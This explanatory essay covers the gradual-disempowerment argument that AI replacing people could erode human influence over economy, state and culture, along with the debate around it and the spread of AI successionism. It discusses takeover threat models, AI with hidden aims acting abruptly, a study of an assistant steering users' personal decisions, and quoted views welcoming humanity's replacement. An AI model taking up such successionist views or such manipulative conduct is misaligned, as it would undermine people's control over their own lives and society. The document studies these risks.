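# Gradual disempowerment and the spread of AI successionism

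## How could people lose control of society without an AI takeover?

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over society through many small replacements of people by artificial intelligence (AI), with no sudden takeover. The idea belongs to the study of existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud developed it at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). In July 2025 they published an eleven-page version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Both versions are conceptual arguments based on how economies, states and cultures work today, and neither reports an experiment. Kulveit has since written about a related belief, successionism, the view that AI replacing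 humanity would be good or should be accepted.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control of society even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. A company replaces its accountants with AI, a ministry replaces its caseworkers, a record label replaces its songwriters, and each AI does the job its owner gave it. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but together they cause harm, with no single culprit or date. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that methods for making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be sufficient, however well they work. Most research on existential risk from AI deals with a different scenario, in which an AI system has aims that its designers did not intend, perhaps hides them for a while, and then acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage.

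### Why society serves people at all

Kulveit and colleagues call a large human arrangement that shapes collective outcomes a *societal system*, and they focus on the economy, the state and culture. They call such a system *aligned* to the extent that it gives people what they want. (Elsewhere in AI research, alignment usually means how well a single AI system fits its designers' aims.) They think today's societal systems are fairly well aligned, but that nothing in the nature of an economy or a state guarantees this.

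Part of the alignment is explicit and comes from deliberate acts such as voting or choosing which products to buy. The rest is implicit and comes from the systems' need for human work and cooperation. For example, a government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated, even if no voter asks for a clinic or a school. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that people easily overlook this implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

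If AI can do the work more cheaply, the clinic and the school lose their fiscal justification, so implicit alignment weakens. Explicit alignment weakens too. Consumers' choices matter only in proportion to the money they spend, and most people get their money from work. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers. An election depends on officials to carry out the result, and they know that taxpayers, clerks and soldiers might stop cooperating if they ignored it. If the state no longer needs those people, elections can continue, but officials have less reason to honor the results.

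A system can depend on people and still treat them badly. Plantation owners in the Americas depended entirely on enslaved workers and treated them with extreme cruelty. People's protection comes from being able to withhold work that others need, and slavery took that ability away by force. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge such history, including seized property, revoked rights and genocide. They claim only that in every historical case the system still ran on people, who therefore kept some influence over it, and that a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. A system that ran on AI could fail to support those needs and keep running.

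*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI could make existing faults worse. For example, a company that earns more when its users cannot put their phones down already has an incentive that conflicts with their interests. Its staff can try only so many ways of exploiting that incentive in a year, but an AI system that tests thousands of variants a day would exploit it much more.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to describe ordinary people's share of the present economy. Consumer spending is about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year, and labour receives about 60% of income. Wages give people money to spend, and their spending gives firms a reason to produce what people want.

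Official statistics support the consumption figure. Consumer spending was 67.9% of GDP in 2024, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The share was about 60% through the 1960s and 48.4% in 1944, when the war took a large part of what the country made. The US economy was growing fast in 1944, so output can be high without households buying most of it, as long as some other buyer takes the rest.

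Labour's share of income has been falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put workers' compensation at 52.8% of output in the US nonfarm business sector in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose 2.2% while inflation-adjusted hourly compensation fell 0.1%. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) used another measure, reporting that employee compensation made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. These figures divide pay by different totals, so comparing either with the paper's 60% doesn't show a trend. AI is also not the obvious cause. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the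 economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

Once AI can do most jobs, the argument goes, companies would replace people with it mainly because of competition. Suppose a law firm replaces the junior lawyers who review contracts with AI at a tenth of the cost and lowers its prices. A competing firm must do the same or lose its clients, however much its partners value their staff. Managers then face the same pressure. If AI can make purchasing decisions faster than a person can check them, a company that has a manager approve each one will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressures to lose out eventually to those who don't. They also doubt that people who lose their jobs would find other work, as most did when earlier machines replaced them, because AI would compete in almost every function, including decision-making, art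 and companionship.

People could become richer and still lose influence over the economy. For example, suppose people today receive 90 of the 100 units of income in an economy. Decades later, the economy generates 2,000 units, most of them in AI-run firms that trade with one another, and people receive 180. If prices stay the same, people can buy twice as much as before. But their share of income has fallen from 90% to 9%, and their influence over what the economy produces has fallen with it.

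Prices may not stay constant. Suppose people earn 90 units of money today and spend a third of it on land and energy, which buys 30 units. Later their income doubles to 180, and they still spend a third of it on land and energy. If the price has tripled, that 60 buys only 20 units. They could still buy 30 by spending half their income, which would leave 90 for everything else, compared with 60 today. But if the price rises more than sixfold, their entire income won't cover the land and energy they use now.

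This could happen without anyone wishing people harm. AI-run firms also need land and electricity, and in the illustration, income that does not go to people grows from 10 units to 1,820. If the amount of land is fixed and everyone spends the same fraction of income on it, the price of land rises twentyfold and people's share of it falls from 90% to 9%. AI could help produce far more energy, however, and cheaper goods of other kinds would offset part of the loss. How much the cost of necessities would rise is therefore an empirical question.

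Disempowerment can be relative or absolute, though discussions often conflate the two. In *relative disempowerment*, people lose their share of influence but may live well, perhaps better than they do now. In *absolute disempowerment*, they may also be unable to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. People with twice today's income but only 9% of the total are relatively disempowered, as long as prices hold. They would also struggle to prevent absolute disempowerment, because others could outbid them for land. Whether comfort without influence would be acceptable depends on one's values.

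### The state

Government is the obvious protection against such an economy, but governments also depend on people in ways that AI could end, most plainly for tax. Rich countries raise most of their revenue from wages, payrolls and consumption, so their governments lose money when citizens are idle, ill or in revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens had representation.

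Rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil, are a partial precedent. Saudi Arabia levies no income tax on wages, gives many of its citizens public jobs and has never held an election for a national legislature. Many Saudis live comfortably with little say over their government, a condition close to relative disempowerment.

The Saudi precedent could overstate or understate the damage AI would do. Norway also grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil arrived. Today's democracies likewise already have courts, parties and a free press, which is a reason to expect less damage than the Saudi case suggests. But the damage could also be greater, because every oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and workers, whether citizens or foreigners, and a state with capable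 enough AI might need very few.

A ruler who orders violence needs soldiers and police willing to carry it out. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite units balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If armed drones and surveillance systems worked without human operators, nobody would be there to refuse. Rulers would also have less reason to avoid provoking the public in ordinary times, because they would no longer have to worry that troops drawn from that public might refuse orders.

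Law and administration give people leverage because the clerks, inspectors and judges who apply the rules can object to an order, interpret it narrowly or leak it. AI might do much of this work faster and, in many cases, more fairly. But if AI systems also drafted the statutes and argued about them in court, the law could become so long and intricate that no citizen or legislator could follow it. Elections could still take place on schedule, with elected members voting on texts that they could evaluate only by asking another AI.

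### Culture

Culture is harder to picture as a system that might stop serving people, since no institution runs it. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) uses the example of the large crosses on Alpine summits. Human biology does not explain why anyone would want a cross on top of a mountain, and economists do not usually try to. Explaining the crosses requires some notion of customs that people learn from one another.

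*Cultural evolution* is change in culture through variation, copying and selection. The ideas, practices and stories that people copy are often called *memes*. Kulveit's standard example is Black Forest cake. Cooks alter the recipe, other cooks copy the versions they like, and a version that photographs well may now have an advantage because people share pictures of it. A meme is "fit" if it spreads, even if it is false or bad for the people who adopt it.

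Humans have nevertheless kept memes within bounds, because only they could copy them. No cake recipe is millions of words long, since no cook could pass it on, and no established recipe kills the cook. Kulveit argues that such limits are hard to notice because people have never seen an alternative, and gives an early, harmless example of one. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The source was an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to support using an eighth of a cup of glue. AI systems did not spread the idea by themselves, since people wrote both the joke and the article. But the case does show, as the argument requires, that a recipe can gain copies without any cook thinking it is good.

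The essay's central case is the Xhosa cattle-killing. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young woman of the Xhosa people in southern Africa, had a vision that if the Xhosa killed all their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British colonizers. The idea seemed less strange to the people who heard it than it does now. According to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, an article in the *Journal of African History*, an epidemic of lungsickness in 1854 had killed over 100,000 Xhosa cattle. The Xhosa blamed witchcraft for the contamination and believed they had to slaughter the tainted animals before they infected the pure herd that was about to rise. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved to death.

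Nobody believes the prophecy today, and Kulveit explains this by analogy with disease. Epidemiologists describe a trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how well it spreads. Ebola kills so many of its hosts so quickly that it has few chances to reach new ones, whereas COVID-19 left most of its hosts alive and spread worldwide. An idea that destroys its believers likewise destroys its means of spreading. Kulveit observes that the harmful ideologies that last tend to direct the harm at some other group. This has limited how bad an idea could be for the people who held it and still survive.

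A virus that circulates mainly in one species and only occasionally infects a second can keep spreading however deadly it is to the second, because it doesn't need that species to survive. Kulveit worries that people could become like the second species. Ideas that AI systems generate, store and pass to one another would no longer need living human hosts, so they could be very bad for people without dying out.

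The Xhosa case does not fit this account neatly. The Xhosa people survived, and number 9.2 to 9.6 million today according to a reader's comment under the essay. The belief died out while many former believers were still alive. A more likely explanation is that the prophecy named a day for the resurrection and the day passed without a resurrection. If so, harmful ideas have been held in check both by the deaths of believers and by survivors' ability to see that an idea had failed. Copying by AI removes the first check. The second would still work against another cattle-killing, but would work poorly against an idea whose damage was slow or hard to trace.

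Another reader asked why ideas that no longer depended on people would be hostile to them rather than indifferent. Kulveit's essay partly answers this. It treats mass self-destruction as the less likely danger and gives more weight to ideas that persuade people to put large amounts of resources into having AI spread them. Selection would favor these harmful ideas because the resources would help produce more copies of them. In the discussion under the essay, Kulveit listed other possibilities, including an AI-mediated culture that gradually restricts people's freedom in order to prevent harm. These are conjectures, and nobody has yet observed a culture that exists mainly among AI systems and draws resources away from people on a large scale.

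Culture also differs from the economy and the state in that it shapes what people want. As Kulveit puts it, "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle." This creates a difficulty for the 2025 paper's definition of alignment as the degree to which a system gives people what they want. Under that definition, a society that changed people's wishes and then satisfied them would count as well aligned. Calling it misaligned requires a standard other than people's current wishes, which the definition does not provide.

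### Why repairing one system can move the problem to another

A seemingly simple response to the economic part of the argument is to tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. In the illustration above, a tax of about 10% on the 1,820 units that do not go to people would double human income from 180 to 360. Restoring people's original 90% share would take about 89% of those units, but nobody needs that much to live well.

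Someone who lives on a public income depends on a single payer that needs nothing in return, as citizens of a rentier state do. Workers today have more leverage, because employers need workers too and a worker can often leave for another employer. Redistribution can therefore solve poverty while shifting the problem of power from the economy to the state. People keep their income for as long as they keep control of the government, which by then has lost most of its other reasons to listen to them.

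Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies that profit from replacing people spend part of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion. Favourable laws and attitudes let the companies replace more people, which gives them more money to spend on influence. Cultural change could also lead voters to give up their protections willingly. If voters came to believe that AI systems deserved resources more than people did, they could vote away their own income without fraud or a coup.

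These connections can also work in people's favor. A government that voters still controlled could restrain the companies, and a public that valued its independence could insist that it do so. Much depends on which system weakens first. "Gradual Disempowerment" warns that people who had lost their wages, their power to strike and their influence as taxpayers would have little left with which to win any of them back, and it therefore considers the loss effectively irreversible. Because humans need a good deal of land, energy and food, it says the loss could plausibly end in extinction, even if no person or machine had set out to cause it.

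## Is gradual disempowerment likely, and could people stop it?

### Ownership

In the illustration where people's share of income falls from 90% to 9%, most of the income goes to AI-run firms. But somebody presumably owns those firms, and if the owners are people, the profits are human income and the human share need not fall. This is the main economic objection in Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes that drew replies from Kulveit and others.

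Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but sees no reason why AI systems would own property. A person can compete by letting an AI invest her money unsupervised and keeping the returns. If AI systems did earn wages, anyone could run more copies of them, and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of the computers they run on. They would have little left to save, and governments could tax whatever remained. People would still have most of the money to spend, so as consumers they would continue to steer the economy and culture. He does expect power to become very concentrated, because few people own much capital. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with aims its designers did not intend.

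Landowning aristocracies are the usual counterexample. Before the Industrial Revolution they held most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled its politics, yet within a century or two they had become minor players, in many countries without violence. Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories, and owning farmland did not guarantee a share of the factories. Investing across the whole economy is difficult even today, because index funds mostly buy established companies, while much of the growth in a new industry goes to start-ups that outsiders can't easily invest in. Landowners also could not tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they could not raise the rent to match, and the industrialist kept the difference.

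Millidge argues that any such leak compounds, so the original owners' share shrinks towards zero unless they capture all of the gains, but the size of the leak greatly affects how fast this happens. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, growing about a thousandfold. If human owners capture 99% of the growth on their capital, their holdings multiply by 1.99 with each doubling, and they end up with 95% of everything. If they capture only half of the growth, their holdings multiply by 1.5 each time, and they end up with less than 6%. They would still be 58 times richer than when they started, so they would be disempowered only in relative terms and could live very comfortably. Millidge thinks that incumbents today probably capture less than half of the value of growth.

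However, it was other people who overtook the aristocrats. For the analogy to hold, the leaked wealth must go to AI systems that can keep it, and the law currently gives them no property rights. One reader of Millidge's essay added that the outcome would be different if AI systems were loyal to their owners, as if aristocrats with half of the capital had also had half of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, used the English aristocracy as an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' could still kill democracy* (2025). He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep collecting some small rent forever.

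Owning something is also different from controlling it. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster than their owners. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. English kings once had a large say in which customs to collect and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect the money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it is raised or spent. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after defying Parliament again. On that reading, the monarchy's history looks more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

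Davidson's view of culture depends on people recognizing what is good for them. He expects people exploited by AI to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. Kulveit replied that whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He said wealth offers little protection, since anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that Musk has still remained unusually productive and powerful, and that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But those owners may be shareholders of competing firms that want whatever holds attention, as the owners of clickbait sites do now.

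Another commenter was more hopeful because AI could make witty writing easier to produce. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although he attacked its privileges, because no writer who flattered aristocrats was as witty. With AI, groups that defended human interests might produce material as entertaining as their opponents' with 1% of the resources, and people could then pick whichever they liked better. This works only if people already prefer the material that serves them.

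The ownership objection seriously weakens the economic argument. People who stop working can still receive income from what they own, and Kulveit and his coauthors have not shown what would make them lose it. Their better reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. People who lose their savings today can still work, but in an automated economy nearly everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if she loses her pension.

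### Elections, police and property rights

A commenter who lives in Belgium asked what people would lose if the state kept enforcing property rights. If a robot attacks someone there, the police disable it. People whose labor nobody wants can still buy land and services with dividends from savings invested in companies. The police arrest anyone who tries to seize those savings, and a government that permitted robbery or let the unemployed go destitute would lose the next election. AI systems might overthrow the Belgian government, or a few people with powerful AI might cancel the elections, but researchers were already studying those dangers as takeovers and coups. The commenter would reserve the term *gradual disempowerment* for futures in which Belgium's government never falls and its elections go on as usual.

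Kulveit had listed several harms that fit this description. People might adopt successionism and hand their resources to AI. They might agree to become uploads (hypothetical digital copies of their minds), with unclear results. They might "merge" with AI systems in a way that left the AI in control of them, or they might plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure and lose interest in the outside world. An ideology that claimed to have solved morality might persuade them to sacrifice their wealth for fairly arbitrary purposes. The Belgian police would have no reason to intervene, since everybody involved would have agreed. The commenter accepted that many people might waste their resources like this, but doubted that it was a distinct crisis rather than another case of people choosing badly.

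Even without a coup, officials in a democracy could keep their titles but lose their power. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit asks whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the state as an institution, presidents and ministers might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. Kulveit thinks the first outcome is likely because leaders of large institutions already serve those institutions more than they direct them.

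Davidson finds it hard to see how gradual disempowerment would happen to Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies. There are few of them, they could ask a truthful AI where things were heading, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. One reply was that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Leaders might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the other side, added that promises would be hard to verify. One country's AI could trust a promise from another country's AI only after inspecting that AI's code and training data, and the other country would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets home. He found this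 case more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

Much of this disagreement is about what AI systems will be like. Kulveit says the argument holds for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but he grants that it would fail if AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson thinks merely tolerable AI would soon get better, since millions of AI researchers could work on improving it. But a company might not use the improved version if it were slower or more expensive than a competitor's product, so people could know how to build AI that serves them well and still not have much of it.

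### Resistance

A gradual loss of power leaves people years to notice and react, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can respond. Davidson takes this as a reason to leave much of the work until later, when the problem will be easier to understand and AI can help with it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences focuses on the reaction itself. He objects that feedback in the gradual disempowerment scenario, such as companies' spending on influence, only makes things worse, while the public mostly looks on. In the history he cites, people who lose their livelihoods to machines organize, and what they believe about a technology can matter as much as what it does. He expects conflict between an "AI-loyalist" bloc, whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and a movement of people displaced by it.

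Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The example is awkward for him, and he partly admits this by saying that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The government sent thousands of troops, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines stayed in use. He also cites the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was much more successful. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts in place of writers, and not to force writers to use it.

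The writers won because the studios could not yet make films and series without them. Their success shows that resistance can work, but it is also what Kulveit and colleagues would predict, since they expect people to have leverage for as long as others need their work. It is unclear whether enough people will resist while they still have that leverage. One reason they might, according to Jedlička, is that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may organize better than weavers could. He also points to hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, though he concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread.

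Competition makes restraint harder even where the public wants it. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge, then find that they cannot keep the promise without falling behind other countries. He also thinks protest could provoke repression. A state can tolerate people blocking roads when most of the population has to be at work in the morning. If 30% or 40% of people had all their time free, he argues, the state could not survive the same freedom to protest and would restrict it. It would also no longer need those people to move about freely and do their jobs. Wiblin noted a tension in this account, since people would lose political power because they had become such effective activists. This scenario is closer to the open conflict Jedlička describes than to a quiet decline.

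Jedlička also objects that countries differ. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese state can control both the technology and what the public hears about it. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and doubts that disempowerment would be global. This seems right for the next several years, but over a longer period it depends on whether a country that holds back on AI can remain secure and prosperous beside one that does not.

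### What the evidence can and cannot measure

Estimates of the overall danger are personal judgments. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But that figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks the most likely course is some gradual loss of influence followed by a failure to control AI or a much faster takeover.

Researchers have begun to look for disempowerment on a much smaller scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also took part. The team used Clio, which describes patterns across many conversations without exposing individual ones. They looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs about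 reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They call this disempowerment *potential*, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or did afterwards.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages dozens of times in one conversation, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions on timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me."

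Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This is evidence against Davidson's hope that consumers will steer AI towards what helps them flourish, but it is weak, because a rating records how an answer felt at the time and he expects people to learn from how lives turn out. However, companies can collect ratings immediately, while people may take years to see how a life turned out.

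None of this measures a loss of influence over society, because Sharma and colleagues define empowerment within a person's own situation. Even a prisoner counts as empowered if he sees his circumstances accurately and acts on his own values. A whole population could be empowered in this sense and have no say in its government, and a worker whom a chatbot has misled about her marriage can still go on strike. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link between personal and societal disempowerment. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI subtly changes the values that their work expresses, then more and more of the economy and culture will reflect values that nobody chose.

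Counting how many people use AI would not show whether people are losing power either. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who have AI write all their code may become more powerful as a result. Some delegation is also sensible, since research going back to 1954 has found that statistical predictions can beat human judgment in some fields (Collins 2026, *A gradual disempowerment reading list*). Labour's share of income, which in the United States is at its lowest since 1947 by one official measure, is hard to interpret for a different reason. It would fall equally whether AI firms were escaping human control or making their human shareholders richer, and Davidson expects the latter.

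A better test would measure whether people can still understand and overrule the systems they rely on. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes inserting bad decisions among those a human overseer reviews and checking whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who approves them all provides oversight in name only. A commenter noted that the test would miss cases where overseers spot the error but keep quiet for fear of legal liability, or where their organizations take too long to act on the warning.

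### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. Researchers could measure human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of economic activity. Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets or taxing the revenue AI produces. People could strengthen their own influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, or through AI delegates that argue for each citizen's interests. Finally, researchers could develop a new field to work out how to keep a whole civilization's interacting economies, states and cultures serving its people.

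Limits on AI are the easiest of these options to imagine but the hardest to sustain. Whoever adopts them is at a disadvantage against competitors who don't, so they would probably need international agreement. Davidson prefers to spread ownership. Under his proposal, the state would tax AI to give everyone some capital, which they would have to invest, and they could spend only the returns. People would then not depend on the state choosing to support them each year, although a later government could still repeal the law. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud adds that hardly anyone opposes better institutions, but that designing ones that would still work after people lose their economic value is much harder than ordinary AI safety research.

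Kulveit has complained that many people avoid the problem instead of disputing it, and compares one way of doing so to a shell game. Someone who studies the economy assumes that the state will redistribute the wealth, and someone who studies the state assumes that voters will keep it honest, so each assumes that the difficulty is solved somewhere else. Other people seem to follow the argument and then back away from it. The Belgian example partly resembles the shell game, since the savings depend on the police, the police on the government and the government on the voters. But free countries already rely on checks that support one another, and Kulveit would have to show that they would all weaken together.

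Some readers rejected the diagnosis. One stopped after the summary, finding the scenario unlikely because power would probably be more concentrated and progress faster. Another said people have too little time to evaluate every grand theory about AI. A third asked for a detailed account of what a particular state might look like in five years and how cheap AI labor would change its democracy, so that critics could say which step they did not believe.

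## Why might the belief that AI should replace humanity spread?

Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity, either as ruler of the future or as its inhabitant. People who adopt it might willingly hand their influence to AI. In October 2025 Kulveit published *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why this view may spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit thinks the view is false and dangerous, but mostly leaves the arguments against it to an appendix.

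### Who holds the view

AI researcher Andrew Critch gave successionism its name in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He used the word only for people who expect machines to cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it. The broader sense also includes people who would let AI govern but expect humans to live on in comfort.

Critch worries that such people could shift the economy towards industries that can serve machines, such as mining, construction and freight, and away from those that serve only people, such as healthcare and education. If even 1–10% of people tolerated this shift, Critch expects that they would gain power as the machine industries grew, until they too died and AI replaced them. This could happen even if the AI systems always obeyed their owners and the owners had no shared philosophy. Critch lists motives including hatred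 of humanity, selfishness and romantic love for a chatbot.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the term hides other views that would also end humanity, such as the hope that people will merge with machines or become uploads. Many people with that hope reject successionism because they want the future to belong to transformed humans. Torres expects transformed humans to let everyone else die out as useless and expensive. But this is a prediction, and some people who hold these views say they want both groups to live side by side.

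No good survey shows how common successionism is. Critch guesses from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks that believers are few but hold very influential positions, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the idea as gaining momentum, but cites only a Vox article, which covers an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who wants AI to remain a tool. The organizer, Daniel Faggella, told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

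Existing surveys don't measure support for replacing humanity with AI. In a large 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These estimates don't show whether the researchers would dread or welcome that outcome.

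Public remarks are also hard to count because they can be ambiguous. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time over whether the human race should survive, then said yes. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species that starts up the machines. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as a call for replacement, but Musk did not say what should happen to that species afterwards.

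### Relief from an uncomfortable job

Kulveit starts from *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain keeps models of the world, compares their predictions with what the senses report, and tries to reduce the error. Ideas that people learn from one another become parts of these models. Some spread because they improve predictions, such as the idea that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain. Errors can also arise when two models make contradictory predictions and the person can't drop either. Kulveit uses this to explain cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against a belief.

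He describes five sources of such tension around AI. Marta, a hypothetical engineer at a leading AI company, might feel all of them. She thinks of herself as a good person, but she spends her days making AI more powerful, and she knows the argument that people would probably lose control of minds much more powerful than their own. She is sad that her skills, and perhaps her daughter's, may soon be obsolete. She avoids thinking about a catastrophe because the thought is so dreadful. She doesn't want to end up on the wrong side of history, and everyone she knows says that AI is coming anyway. Finally, she learned from vaccines and electricity that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings about AI.

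Some of Marta's colleagues cope by saying it is better for the good guys to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Others say they must stay close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk isn't very high. These stories ease her guilt, but they don't make human obsolescence less sad. Then somebody at a party tells her that AI systems are humanity's children and will be wiser and happier than people have ever been. If so, she is a hero, she will be proved right, and the future will be good even without people in it.

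Marta doesn't have to examine the argument to spread it. She repeats the version that cheered her up, her friends change it a little and pass it on, and versions that comfort nobody disappear. Kulveit compares this process to a search that nobody directs. He expects it to produce milder justifications more often than successionism. One likely reason is that successionism would horrify people like Marta's parents.

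The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, found that AI builders in San Francisco had a similar mixture of motives: optimism for humanity, a belief that technology can't be stopped and the wish to build a worthy successor. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a big AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though better than everyone dying. He didn't claim to be heroic, and seems to have found some peace simply in thinking that he had no choice. One reader of Kulveit's essay expected this kind of acceptance to be the usual reaction, because it is how many people deal with their own death.

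### The ideas and the people Kulveit quotes

Kulveit thinks successionism combines older ideas, several of which, such as contempt for humanity, have nothing to do with AI. According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Patricia MacCormack calls people "parasitic" and wants them to stop having children for the planet's sake. A person who already thinks this way loses less if AI takes over. Kulveit's own example is Faggella, who tweeted that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth.

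The belief also draws on a nobler idea, the expanding moral circle, which holds that people should extend moral concern to groups they once excluded. Many people in the West grew up admiring civil-rights activists, so they take an accusation of prejudice against digital minds seriously. Larry Page, Google's cofounder, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for wanting to keep humans in charge. However, a being can deserve moral concern without deserving to replace everyone else, so the case for replacing humanity needs a further argument.

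The comparison of AI to children makes replacement seem like the ordinary passing of generations. Kulveit quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Neither quotation is taken out of context. Moravec went on to recommend that people bow out once they can no longer contribute. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when a reporter asked Sutton about AI wiping out humanity, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

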